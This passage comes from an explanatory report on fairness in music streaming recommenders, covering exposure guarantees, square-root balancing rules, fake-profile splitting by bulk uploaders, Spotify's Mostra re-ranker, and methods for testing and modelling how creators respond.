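3. Repeat until the copies run out or the next listener has no new artist to take.
4. Fill any remaining slots in turn with each listener's favourites among the artists she does not have yet, with no limit on copies.

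Because step 3 can end early, a few artists may get fewer exposures than the floor of 20. Biswas and colleagues prove that every artist gets at least one and that, in this example, at least 98% get all 20.

Taking turns also spreads the loss among listeners. It makes their lists envy-free up to one item, meaning that if one listener would rather have another's list, removing a single artist from that list would end the envy. If Ana picks before Ben, he still makes his first pick before her second, so he likes his first at least as much as her second. Likewise, he likes his second at least as much as her third, and so on. Removing Ana's first pick would therefore end any envy Ben has.

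Listeners on a streaming service rarely see one another's lists, so envy itself is not much of a problem. The no-envy condition is still useful because it stops the algorithm from recommending all the unpopular artists to a few people. But it doesn't guarantee quality, since it is also met when everyone's list is equally bad.

The researchers tested FairRec on Last.fm data covering 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists. When each listener got a list of the 20 artists she would probably like most, the less exposed half of the artists received only 11% of all exposure. FairRec brought nearly all artists up to the highest minimum exposure possible and reduced listeners' predicted satisfaction only slightly. But that minimum was just two lists per artist, because 1,892 listeners with 20 slots each have 37,840 slots, or about 2.1 per artist. Appearing in two lists is better than appearing in none,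 but it helps an artist very little.

An extension, FairRecPlus, reduces the remaining envy. After each round of picks, it looks for circles of envy, such as when Ana prefers Ben's list, Ben prefers Cleo's and Cleo prefers Ana's. Each of them then takes the list they prefer, which makes all three better off. Once no circles remain, the algorithm uses any envy that is left to help set the order for later picks. In the tests, envy fell but average satisfaction hardly changed. On data about local businesses in New York, satisfaction rose from 0.9834 to 0.9841 of the maximum. The worst-case computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of listeners, which makes the extension impractical for a large service.

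Do and colleagues compared their welfare function with an earlier version of FairRec on a smaller set of Last.fm artists. When the two methods spread exposure to a similar degree, the worst-served quarter of listeners did about as well under either, but total satisfaction was higher with the welfare function. A service that wants to make artists a simple promise may still prefer FairRec.

### What guarantees cost listeners

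The number of finished plays lost by helping B depends on how much listeners' tastes differ. Listeners finish 70% of her songs on average, but perhaps a quarter of listeners finish 94% and the rest finish 62%. Playing B's songs to that quarter and A's to everyone else gives B 25 slots and yields 83.5 finished plays, compared with 80 from playing A to everyone.

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) prove a general version of this in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*. In their model, each listener gets one recommendation and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. The service gives the worst-off artist as much as possible and then does its best for the worst-off listener. Listeners lose least when the two groups are the same size, and more as one group comes to dominate. In a test recommender the researchers built for scientific preprints, groups of readers with similar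 interests also lost more than groups with varied interests when the system was made fair to authors.

Guarantees reduce satisfaction more when the recommender lists several songs instead of one. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested floors on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. Even the largest possible floor barely reduced average satisfaction with one recommendation per person, but it caused a 15 to 25% drop with ten. They suggest, but have not proved, that this happens because every slot after a person's best match has to go to something less relevant, so the losses from redistributing exposure add up over the list. A listener may love one obscure singer but is unlikely to love ten, so the floor fills her other slots with music she likes less.

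This is a much larger loss than Biswas and colleagues found on Last.fm with lists of 20. The difference may come from the predictions, because if a model predicts that a listener will like thousands of little-known artists almost equally, swapping one for another barely lowers the list's predicted appeal. Neither team asked listeners what they thought of the lists, and Seputis and colleagues used no music data, so a music service can't assume that either figure applies to it.

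Seputis and colleagues also found that moderate floors, at roughly 30 to 60% of the maximum, can improve business results. This finding is less relevant to music because part of the gain came from popular products selling out, which songs never do. Another part came from the researchers' assumption that less popular products were worth more to the company.

Guarantees can also harm some listeners more than others. Greenwood and colleagues show that an algorithm may, in the worst case, recommend the least popular items to newcomers whose tastes are unknown, because its estimates don't indicate that they will mind more than others. This did not happen on average in their tests with preprints. Seputis and colleagues found that some groups of users received recommendations 20 to 40% less relevant than other groups did. They reduced the gap by minimising the average loss of the worst-served groups,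 for example the worst two out of ten, instead of the average loss of everyone.

### When one supplier becomes ten

If G becomes a claimant alongside A and B, the square-root rule gives A about 50 slots, B about 20 and G about 30, and satisfaction falls from 77.5 to 76.5. If G then spreads the same tracks over ten profiles and the service treats each profile as a separate claimant, G's share rises to about 83 slots, while A gets 11 and B gets 7.

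The jump comes from the square roots. One profile with 30 plays contributes √30, or about 5.5, while ten profiles with 3 plays each contribute 10 × √3, or about 17.3. Splitting into k profiles multiplies the weight of a supplier's claim by √k, or by k if the rule uses logarithms instead. Rules that give more priority to artists with few plays therefore give suppliers a larger reward for posing as many artists.

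| Rule | Claimants A and B | Claimants A, B and G | G splits into ten profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction alone | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Floor of 25 each | 75 / 25 / 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | Not possible |
| Maximin | 50 / 50 / 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 8 / 8 / 83 |
| Square root, weight 2.366 | 75 / 25 / 0 | 50 / 20 / 30 | 11 / 7 / 83 |
| Logarithm, weight 3.75 | 75 / 25 / 0 | 49 / 21 / 30 | 9 / 7 / 83 |

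*Slots for A / B / G, with G's profiles added together. Rounding means that some totals are not exactly 100.*

When G splits under the square-root rule, A loses nearly four-fifths of her plays and B loses two-thirds of hers, but listener satisfaction falls only from 76.5 to 75.2. A team that tracked only listener satisfaction would see a drop of less than 2%.

Giving generated music a lower weight doesn't solve the problem unless that weight is zero, because G can make up for the discount by splitting into more profiles. If the service counts G's square root at half weight, G gets about 9 slots instead of 30. But opening four profiles cancels the discount completely, because √4 is 2. A weight of zero would prevent this, but it would also ignore any claim the person behind G has.

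Guarantees of minimum exposure weaken in the same way. In the example with 20,000 slots, FairRec can guarantee each of 1,000 artists 20 exposures. If 9,000 more profiles join, it can guarantee only 2. If one uploader owns all the new profiles, 18,000 of the 20,000 slots are reserved for her. Beyond 20,000 profiles, the guaranteed minimum rounds down to zero. On the Last.fm data, 1,289 extra profiles would have been enough to cut the minimum from 2 to 1. Biswas and colleagues treat each product as a separate producer, and suggest that exposure in proportion to the size of a producer's catalogue is fair. That may be reasonable for a musician with ten albums, but it lets a bulk uploader raise her share as far as she likes by uploading more.

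Even a service that gives no weight to artists' interests can reward copying, because it has to test new songs. Many systems do this with a bandit algorithm, which mostly plays what has worked but reserves some plays for options it knows little about. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under a standard version, a supplier always increases their expected reward by adding another copy of their items, because each copy gets its own trial plays.

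One way to stop owners from gaining trial plays by uploading copies is to choose the owner first and then one of her songs. Extra copies then compete for that owner's trial plays and only make her best song harder to find. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) shows that this method fails when owners are unsure how good their own songs are, but gives a modified version that works. Both versions assume that the service knows who owns each song.

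A better formula can't remove the need to know which accounts belong to the same person. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that if a measure of inequality never changes when someone splits their holdings among several accounts, it can depend only on the total amount held. A recommender has a fixed number of slots to divide, so such a measure would give every division the same score. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) shows that an allocation can be fair among accounts without being meaningfully fair among the people who control them.

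### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have faced a similar problem. Tideman (1987) begins *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with his own run for class treasurer at age 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. The two friends split their supporters, and he won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the group between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the group wins or whether any particular candidate outside it wins. In his class election a clone hurt its own side, but clones help their side under other rules, including the Borda count, the square-root rule and the exposure guarantee.

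The equivalent condition for a recommender would be that opening another profile changes neither the owner's total plays nor anyone else's. The square-root rule meets this condition if it adds up the plays of all G's profiles before taking the square root. The division then returns to about 50, 20 and 30, however many profiles G has. Likewise, a guarantee of 20 exposures would apply to each owner, with listeners' preferences determining how they are divided among her profiles. If one person owned all 9,000 extra profiles, there would be 1,001 owners, and each could still count on 19 exposures.

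Tideman's definition identifies clones from the ballots alone, and a service could try something similar by grouping tracks that sound alike. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) studies ways of weighting items so that near-copies share one weight. This works against an uploader who posts the same piano piece under ten names. But one person can also use a generator to run a jazz profile, a metal profile and eight others with nothing in common. Listeners would not rank these profiles together, so they aren't clones in Tideman's sense. Grouping by sound might also make two honest folk singers share a weight because they sound almost identical.

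Burnat and Davidson (2026) draw the same distinction in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, which is about paying people for data used to train AI. In their simulations, suppliers who submitted copies under several names raised their payments to 1.74 times the honest amount. Grouping similar items reduced this to 0.96 times. When a supplier divides different items among several names, the buyer can't detect this from similarity and needs other evidence that the names belong to the same supplier.

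### What verifying owners would require

The service first needs to know that a real person or company is behind each profile. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a well-known result by the computer scientist John Douceur that a system can't realistically prevent fake identities without a central authority to vouch for people. A streaming service is better placed than most systems because it can act as that authority or appoint one. But distributors deliver most new recordings, so they would have to verify their customers' identities and pass on a consistent identifier for each one. If two distributors gave the same uploader different identifiers, the service would count her twice.

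The service then has to find out which profiles belong together. Burnat and Davidson list account links, patterns of behaviour, licence records and identity checks as possible evidence. Payment details would also help, but the payee is not always the right party to count. A label may collect royalties for 500 musicians who should each have a separate claim, while a bulk uploader may set up 500 companies that should share one. The service therefore has to identify who made the music, and it needs a policy for people who play in several groups.

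If the service fails to link accounts that share an owner, that supplier can collect extra slots. Linking two different people by mistake can be worse for the weaker of them. If the service wrongly treated A and B as one owner, dividing plays between them would have no benefit under the square-root rule, so A would get all 100 slots and B would go from 25 plays to none. The service should require good evidence before linking accounts, and B would need to be able to find out about the link and challenge it.

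Charging a fee for each profile would be simpler. In the example, G's second profile brings about 17 extra slots and the tenth fewer than 2, so even a modest fee would eventually make further splitting unprofitable. But the second profile would probably still earn more than the fee, which might also discourage an amateur with one song.

Doing nothing also harms newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises an argument by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new identities are easy to create, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. A music service with this problem would have to withhold trial plays from every unknown profile, so debut artists would lose plays because of bulk uploaders. Friedman and Resnick's solution is a free identity that nobody can replace with a new one. Artists could still release music under several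 stage names, as long as the service knew which names belonged to the same person.

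## Building the rule into a ranking system and testing it

Once a service has chosen a balancing rule and knows which profiles belong to which people, it still has to implement the rule in software and test how it affects listeners and artists. Spotify researchers published several attempts between 2018 and 2022. Since then, other teams have tested re-ranking on real listeners and adjusted the inner workings of trained models.

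### Where to apply the rule

Engineers can build the rule into the training objective, which is the quantity a model learns to maximise. For example, they can penalise the model when its scores rise with a song's popularity, or train it to predict a mix of goals instead of satisfaction alone. This approach suits goals that rarely change and errors that come from the model itself, such as YouTube Music's low forecasts for new songs. The objective is a poor place for a weight managers will want to adjust, because each change means retraining the model.

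Re-ranking, such as adding a bonus for newcomers, reorders the list a model has scored without changing the model. The service can change the bonus in minutes and compare the lists before and after to see which song took another's place. But re-ranking can only promote songs that earlier stages have found, so a bonus can't help a local newcomer if the candidate generators supply 10,000 songs and none is hers.

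Online learning adjusts the recommendations as results arrive, usually with a bandit algorithm. It suits new songs because it collects data on them that a trained model lacks. However, listeners must hear trial plays of songs they may not like, and suppliers may upload copies of a song to get more trials.

A service can combine these methods. It could use a bandit to give a new song its first few hundred plays, train its model not to score songs lower for having little data, and re-rank the results to meet an exposure guarantee.

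### Spotify's work from 2018 to 2021

*Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018) studied how a streaming service could weigh relevance to the listener against fair representation of artists. *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3* (Mehrotra and Carterette, 2020) lists the basic policies: maximise relevance, maximise fairness, choose between the two goals at random, or combine them in one score. The 2018 study found that combining the goals made representation substantially fairer with no noticeable decline in satisfaction. The researchers estimated this from past data to avoid running many live tests.

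They also proposed a personalised policy that accounts for how well each listener tolerates the fairer recommendations. Suppose half of a service's listeners finish 2 fewer songs in every 100 when it plays them lesser-known artists, and the other half finish 20 fewer. Spreading 100 plays of lesser-known artists evenly across all listeners loses 11 finished plays, while giving them all to the tolerant half loses only 2. The tolerant listeners then bear the whole loss, although it is small.

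A bandit that Mehrotra, Niannan Xue and Mounia Lalmas published in 2020 learned while it ran. As Mehrotra and Carterette describe it, the algorithm works like this:

1. Begin by giving every possible recommendation the same probability.
2. Estimate how well each one would do on every goal for the current listener, using a linear formula fitted to earlier results.
3. Shift the probabilities towards a higher combined score and draw a recommendation at random.
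4. Record the listener's response and update the estimates.

The combined score is a generalized Gini function, as *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking* (2022) explains, but it sorts goals instead of artists. It gives the largest weight to the lowest-scoring goal, so it protects a neglected goal but not a neglected artist. The combined score also depends on how the service scales each goal. Suppose the weights are 1 and ½. Playlist P scores 0.8 for satisfaction and 0.2 for exposure, and playlist Q scores 0.5 and 0.4. Q wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the service rescaled exposure so that those scores halved to 0.1 and 0.2, P would win by 0.50 to 0.45.

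In one experiment, the goals were all measures of listener behaviour, such as clicks, listening time and the number of songs played. Optimising them together improved each measure more than optimising it alone, perhaps because each is a noisy sign of the same enjoyment. The researchers then added a goal for exposure by gender, and that measure rose significantly without loss on the listener measures. Mehrotra and Carterette conclude that listeners and artists are not necessarily in a zero-sum game. That may be true, but artists still compete with one another for a fixed number of slots.

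In 2021, Mehrotra turned to the order of songs in a session. One paper balanced familiar music against discoveries. Another, *Multi-objective diversification via Submodular Counterfactual Scoring for Track Sequencing on Spotify*, reports that a scoring method much like Mostra's helped balance several goals in a large live test. A live test is better evidence than an estimate from old data, but success across several goals doesn't show how much satisfaction listeners gave up for any one goal.

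In *Target Aware Aggregate Diversification in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Anderton and colleagues took a more direct approach, in which the platform sets a target share of recommendations for popular, middling and obscure items, then tries to meet the targets while staying as close as possible to listeners' preferences. Outsiders could easily check such targets if the platform published them, but the platform alone would still decide what is fair.

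### How Mostra orders a playlist

Mostra, the 2022 system with four yes-or-no labels, combines prediction and re-ranking. Bugliarello and colleagues trained and tested it on a week of Spotify data covering 10 million users and more than 500 million radio-style sessions.

Its encoder, the part that predicts satisfaction, processes up to 100 candidate tracks together so that it can compare each one with the alternatives. The data for each track cover its sound, length and popularity, the other tracks people play it with, and how closely it matches the listener's taste. The encoder learns only from whether listeners finished or skipped tracks. The system applies the other three goals when it builds the playlist, so designers can change them without retraining.

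A procedure called beam search then fills the playlist one place at a time. It keeps several promising partial playlists and extends each of them, so that one early choice doesn't fix all the later ones. At each place, Mostra takes these steps:

1. Find r̂, the highest predicted satisfaction among the remaining tracks.
2. Discard every track whose prediction r falls too far below it, keeping those for which (r̂ − r)/r̂ < ε.
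3. Add a bonus of (1/n) Σ √cⱼ, where n is the place in the playlist and cⱼ is the number of tracks so far, including this one, that carry label j.
4. Keep the partial playlists with the highest totals.

Suppose the system is filling third place, the first two songs were by emerging artists, and ε is 5%. The best remaining track has a prediction of 0.60 and no labels, so the cutoff is 0.57. With the bonus, its score is 0.60 + √2/3, or 1.07. A track by another emerging artist with a prediction of 0.58 scores 0.58 + √3/3, or 1.16. A track with the same prediction by an established artist who is new to the listener scores 0.58 + (√2 + √1)/3, or 1.38, and takes third place. A track with all three labels and a prediction of 0.50 is excluded because its prediction is below the cutoff.

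The predictions for tracks that pass the cutoff differ by less than 0.03, while the bonuses differ by up to 0.33, so the cutoff provides nearly all of the listener's protection. The square roots encourage variety among goals but don't spread exposure among artists. A playlist that gave every emerging-artist slot to one singer would get the same bonus as one that divided the slots among ten.

### What Mostra gained and lost

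The researchers scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it put tracks with a given label in the top five, giving more credit for higher positions. SetRank, their main comparison, orders tracks by predicted satisfaction alone.

| Method | Finished by the listener | Emerging artist | Artist new to the listener | Promoted by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetRank | 68.8 | 45.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
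| Mostra, ε = 1% | 69.6 | 46.6 | 16.8 | 31.1 |
| Mostra, ε = 5% | 67.7 | 51.1 | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| Mostra, ε = 10% | 66.3 | 53.9 | 24.0 | 39.8 |
| Weighted sum, small bonus | 69.5 | 47.2 | 16.9 | 31.4 |
| Weighted sum, larger bonus | 64.9 | 61.5 | 26.9 | 45.2 |
| Model trained on all four goals | 53.7 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 40.4 |

With ε at 10%, the score for emerging artists rose by 18%, promoted tracks gained 38%, and the satisfaction score fell by 3.6%. Building all four goals into training helped new and emerging artists far more but lowered satisfaction by 15 points, though a better mix of goals might have lowered it less. The paper also reports that Mostra beat SetRank on satisfaction while raising discovery by 10%. The table doesn't support this, because discovery fell slightly in the only setting where satisfaction rose.

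The weighted sum, which adds 0.01 or 0.1 to a track's score for each label, performs better than the paper's conclusions suggest. If a service used the larger bonus in 69% of sessions and the smaller one in the rest, its average satisfaction score would equal Mostra's 66.3. Its score for emerging artists would be about 57 instead of 54, and its other scores would be about the same. Mostra's advantage is that it limits the loss of predicted satisfaction at each position. With the larger bonus, a track with a predicted satisfaction of 0.51 and all three labels could replace one with 0.80 and no labels, which Mostra would not allow.

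When the researchers set Mostra to optimise only satisfaction and exposure for emerging artists, it scored six points higher than SetRank on emerging artists and one point higher on satisfaction, but discovery fell by 1.4 points. Some of the extra exposure may therefore have gone to listeners who already knew the artists, which pleases those listeners but does less to build an audience.

### Why past sessions don't show the cost

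In the Spotify logs behind Mostra, satisfaction was unrelated to the share of emerging artists, but giving these artists more slots could still lower satisfaction.

Suppose a service gives emerging artists 20 of every 100 slots, choosing the listeners who like them most, and those listeners finish 70% of the songs. Listeners also finish 70% of songs by established artists, so satisfaction in the logs appears unrelated to whether an artist is emerging. The next 20 slots would have to go to listeners who like emerging artists less and might finish only 55% of the songs. Doubling emerging artists' share would then reduce finished plays from 70 to 67 per 100 slots. The logged average covers only the slots the service chose to give emerging artists, so it may not predict the effect of giving them more.

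The lower satisfaction in sessions with more unfamiliar artists may be misleading for a similar reason. A service may play more unfamiliar artists when it knows little about a listener's taste, and it would then get more skips whatever it played. People looking for new music may also skip quickly until they find something they like, and still be very happy with the session.

Mostra's test has the same limitation, because it reordered tracks from sessions that Spotify's existing system had already put together. It shows the effect of moving emerging artists up a playlist, but not of including more of them.

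### Asking listeners about less popular songs

In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) asked 40 Spotify users about recommendations that contained many more obscure songs. They defined the tail as the least popular songs that together drew 20% of listening in their data. These songs made up 76% of all songs. Each participant got three lists of 25 songs in random order, could listen to them, and chose five from each to add to a playlist. One list came from a standard recommender and contained no tail songs.

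The other lists came from re-ranking the standard recommender's top 5,000 songs, since a shorter list might not have contained enough tail songs. A method called Calibrated Popularity matched each person's mix of popular and obscure music, and tail songs made up 28% of its lists. FA*IR guaranteed places to tail songs regardless of the person's taste, and they made up 81% of its lists.

Neither method significantly changed how satisfied people were with the lists, the songs they chose or the system. People did notice that the FA*IR songs were less popular and less familiar. Lower familiarity made the recommendations seem worse, but it also strengthened people's sense of discovery, which made the recommendations seem better. These effects roughly cancelled out.

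This is encouraging, because FA*IR changed the lists drastically. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out harm. With 40 answers per list, a comparison of two lists would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten. None of the participants had mainstream taste by the researchers' definition, so the people most likely to object to obscure music were missing. The task also asked people to explore, and someone playing music while cooking dinner may care much less about discovery.

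### Steering a model's popularity level

A newer approach changes a model's internal calculations while it makes a recommendation. It needs no retraining, and because it acts before the final ranking, it can bring in songs that a short candidate list would leave out. PopSteer, which Parviz Ahmadov and Masoud Mansoury published in 2025, finds the units in a model that represent popularity and switches them off, so that every user is recommended less popular songs.

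Schirmer and colleagues adjust each person's recommendations separately with a method called SPREE:

1. Run artificial histories through the model, some with only popular items and others with only unpopular ones.
2. Subtract the model's average internal state for the popular histories from its average for the unpopular ones. The result, v, is a direction that points towards less popular items.
3. Train a simple model to estimate each person's error, e, which is the share of their history that is less popular than the median recommendation, minus one half.
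4. Replace the internal state x with x + λev, where λ sets the overall strength.

If 70% of a listener's history is less popular than her median recommendation, e is 0.2 and SPREE moves her recommendations towards obscure music. If the share is 45%, e is −0.05 and SPREE moves them slightly towards popular music.

In tests on films, beers and Tokyo visits, SPREE reduced the popularity calibration error by 4 to 16% when its strength was set so that accuracy fell by at most 10%. PopSteer increased the error. But SPREE does little for obscure suppliers as a group. The researchers describe it as roughly zero-sum, because some people get more popular items while others get less popular ones. On the beer data, the average logarithm of popularity rose by 4%, so a typical recommendation became about a quarter more popular. A music service could use such a method to find the right listeners for obscure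 artists, but it would need a separate rule to give those artists more exposure.

### Testing on old data

Offline replay uses logs from an old system to estimate what a new one would have achieved. It takes few resources and doesn't expose listeners to bad playlists. But the old system decided who heard what, which can bias the estimate. If it played a folk singer only to folk fans, her songs will look more widely appealing than they are.

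Joachims, London and colleagues explain how to correct for this by treating each recommendation as an intervention, much like a treatment in a medical trial. The usual correction gives more weight to choices that the old system rarely made. Suppose it chose song A 900 times and song B 100 times, at random, and listeners finished A 540 times and B 50 times. A new system would choose each song half of the time. Each play of A then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, and each play of B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1:

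estimated completion rate = (540 × 0.556 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = 55%

This is correct, because listeners finish 60% of plays of A and 50% of plays of B. The method works only if the old system chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. If the old system played B only once in 1,000 choices, that single play would get a weight of 500, and the estimate would be almost useless. If it never played B, there would be nothing to weight. Replay is therefore least reliable for rarely played artists, whom a fairness rule is meant to help.

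Replay also can't show changes that take time. A log of last month's skips doesn't show whether a listener would have grown to like a new genre, or whether an artist with a larger audience would have made another album.

### Testing on listeners

In an A/B test, the service applies the new rule to a random group of listeners and keeps the old one for everyone else. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups is then due to the rule. The test can detect small losses if it includes enough plays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completed plays from 60% to 59.4%, the service needs about 105,000 independent plays in each group. It actually needs more, because plays by the same person tend to resemble each other, but a service with millions of users can easily collect enough.

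A test's duration is more of a problem than its size. A two-week test can show whether people skip more songs, but it can hardly show whether they tire of the service or discover a favourite band. The service should also report results separately for people with mainstream and niche tastes, because an average loss of 1% could mean that one listener in ten loses 10%.

### Why artists interfere with one another

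An A/B test on listeners is much less informative about artists, because every artist has listeners in both groups. The service can count an artist's plays in each group, but it can't observe how she would live on the income from only one. The groups also affect each other if they share a model. When a new song gets plays in the test group, the model learns from them and may also start recommending the song to the other group. This shrinks the difference between the groups, so the test underestimates the rule's effect.

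Choosing artists at random instead creates a different problem, because the artists compete for the same slots. Suppose 100 emerging artists share 1,000 slots, ten each. The service gives a bonus to a random 50, who rise to 14 slots each while the rest fall to 6. The bonus appears to be worth eight slots per artist, but every slot those 50 gained came from the other emerging artists. If the service gave the bonus to all 100 and they still shared only 1,000 slots, they would be back to an average of ten each.

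To detect this, the service can randomise both sides, so that only half of the listeners get the rule and only half of the artists get a bonus from it. If each half of the listeners has 1,000 slots for these artists, the results per artist might be:

| | Artists with the bonus | Other emerging artists |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners with the new rule | 14 | 6 |
| Listeners with the old rule | 10 | 10 |

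The bottom row shows what artists would have received without the bonus. With the bonus, the favoured artists gained four slots and the others lost four, so emerging artists as a group gained nothing. If the slots had come from stars instead, the figures in the upper row might have been 14 and 10, and emerging artists as a group would have gained. The service would still need a separate copy of the model for each of the two groups of listeners, with each copy learning only from its own group.

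A service could also introduce the rule in some countries and not in others. This test would show more of what happens when everyone gets the rule, including effects on income and on how much music artists release. But a test of ten countries has only ten independent cases, and many artists have audiences in several of those countries. Switching the rule on and off every week would provide more comparisons, but the rule's effects could last beyond the week, as the gains from New Music Friday did.

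### Signs that a rule is failing

A rule can improve its target measure without doing artists much good. A service should watch for these problems during a test and after it:

- Listeners skip the extra songs. Bugliarello and colleagues compare the number of tracks that a system shows with the number that people play. If emerging artists rise from 100 recommendations to 200 but from 60 completed plays only to 65, most of the new exposure is useless to them.
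- The benefits go to artists just under a popularity threshold. If the rule favours everyone below 10,000 monthly plays, it can meet its target by promoting artists with 9,000 and ignoring those with 50. An artist who passes the threshold may lose the bonus and fall back below it.
- A few artists take most of the gains. The emerging group's share may double because one singer's share grew tenfold.
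- New listeners don't come back for another song by the artist.
- The gains fade. YouTube Music's boost for new songs lasted only a few days, so a test that ended after the first weekend would have looked like a success.

Unheard uploads can also change who qualifies for help. Bugliarello and colleagues give the example of counting artists as emerging if their popularity is in the middle half of all artists. In a catalogue of 1,000 artists, those ranked 251 to 750 from the bottom qualify. If 1,000 profiles with no plays are added, the middle half becomes 500 of those profiles and the 500 least popular of the original artists. The artists originally ranked 501 to 750 lose their status without gaining any listeners. A threshold based on number of plays, applied to people instead of profiles, avoids this.

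### How large the trade-off looks in different tests

The tests produced different results for how much listeners lose when artists get more exposure, partly because they changed exposure by very different amounts. Data from past sessions suggest that listeners lose nothing when emerging artists get exposure, but only at the level Spotify had already chosen. Reordering those sessions with Mostra lowered the satisfaction score by 1.6% when it raised the score for emerging artists by 12%, and by 3.6% when it raised that score by 18%. The loss grew faster than the gain, as one would expect if the service uses up the best matches first.

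Results conflicted most for the largest changes. Seputis and colleagues estimated a loss of 15 to 25% for the largest possible guarantees in lists of ten, using predicted relevance and no music data. In a user study, Ungruh and colleagues raised the share of tail songs from zero to 81% and found no significant loss. The first estimate may be too high because relevance predicted from past behaviour leaves out the pleasure of discovering something. The user study invited people to discover things, which may have led it to understate the loss.

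Live tests are the best evidence in principle, but the published ones don't measure how much listener satisfaction falls when emerging artists get more exposure. Taken together, the results make it likely that a service can give emerging artists a modest number of well-chosen slots while reducing satisfaction by a few percent or less. They don't show how quickly satisfaction falls beyond that. A service could find out by giving random groups of listeners different amounts of extra exposure to emerging artists, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20% of slots, for six months. If it also randomised artists, the test would show how much of the added exposure was taken from stars and how much from other struggling artists.

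## Predicting how creators respond to nearly free generation

Most tests of ranking rules keep the catalogue fixed and change only who hears which song, but creators react to the ranking. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) note in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* that artists have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments. A ranker that learns from completed plays gives artists a reason to shorten their songs, because a listener who loses interest after two minutes finishes a two-minute song but only half of a four-minute one. A rule that works well with the current catalogue may therefore make the catalogue worse over time.

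Researchers model these reactions as a simple game. Creators choose what to make and how much effort to put in, the recommender allocates exposure, and each creator tries to maximise exposure minus cost. The game is in equilibrium when no creator could do better by changing only her own choice.

### Competing for exposure before generative AI

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with two suppliers and three users. In musical terms, a guitarist can release one of two songs, and a pianist has only one. The numbers show how much each listener would enjoy each song.

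| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitarist's first song | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Guitarist's second song | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Pianist's song | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the service plays each listener the available song they like most. The guitarist's first song would attract both Ben and Cleo, who barely likes it but likes the pianist's even less. Total satisfaction would be 2.0. Her second song would raise the total to 2.6 but attract only Cleo, so she releases the first.

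Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that a recommender that always plays something cannot both meet four basic fairness conditions and guarantee a stable outcome. One condition is that two songs a listener likes equally must have the same chance of being played. Their alternative sometimes plays nothing. It sets each song's chance by its Shapley value, the average amount the song adds to the value of the listener's best option over every order in which the songs could arrive. If two songs are worth 0.9 and 0.8 to a listener, the better one has a 50% chance of being played, the other has a 40% chance, and nothing plays the remaining 10% of the time.

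Under this rule, the guitarist expects 0.7 plays from her first song and 1.6 from her second, so she releases the second. Total satisfaction is then about 2.1, even if an empty slot counts as zero. A music stream can't go silent one time in ten, but it could play something from the listener's own library instead.

Creators can also choose a style. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, each listener hears the song that suits her best, and a song's cost rises with its overall quality raised to a power β. Suppose one listener values only folk and another only jazz. A song that suits both of them as well as a specialist song suits one costs 2^(β/2) times as much to make. Creators do better to please both listeners if this is less than twice the cost, which is true when β is below 2, and to specialise when β is above 2. For example, the song costs 1.4 times as much when β is 1 and four times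 as much when β is 4.

In this model, the number of creators doesn't affect whether they specialise, but specialising affects their profits. Competition drives profit to zero if everyone works in the same style, while creators in different styles can earn a profit. A folk singer may therefore depend as much on the recommender distinguishing her listeners from jazz fans as on any bonus for folk.

The most optimistic result from this period is for services that offer users a choice of songs. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the service shows each user the K most relevant items, that users choose among them partly by chance, and that creators earn more when users enjoy their work more. It proves that users then lose at most a small share of the best possible satisfaction to competition among creators. The loss shrinks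 slowly as K grows, in proportion to 1/log K.

The result depends on all of these assumptions. Paying the guitarist by satisfaction would not be enough to change her choice, because her first song would still earn 1.1 from Ben and Cleo, while her second would earn only 0.9 from Cleo. The result applies better to a page of suggestions than to a smart speaker that plays one song at a time.

### Whether human creators survive a generator

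Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, add a generator that learns from what people make. If s is the total work of all human creators, adjusted for quality, the generator produces αsᵇ. Here α measures how efficiently it uses the data, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how fast it improves as data grow. A creator who contributes x then earns:

payoff = traffic × x / (s + αsᵇ) − cost of x

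If α and b are both 1, the generator competes as strongly as all the human creators together and takes half the traffic. If traffic is fixed and every extra unit of work costs the same, human creators respond by producing half as much. If α is 9 instead, they produce 90% less. They never stop completely, because the generator's output falls along with theirs.

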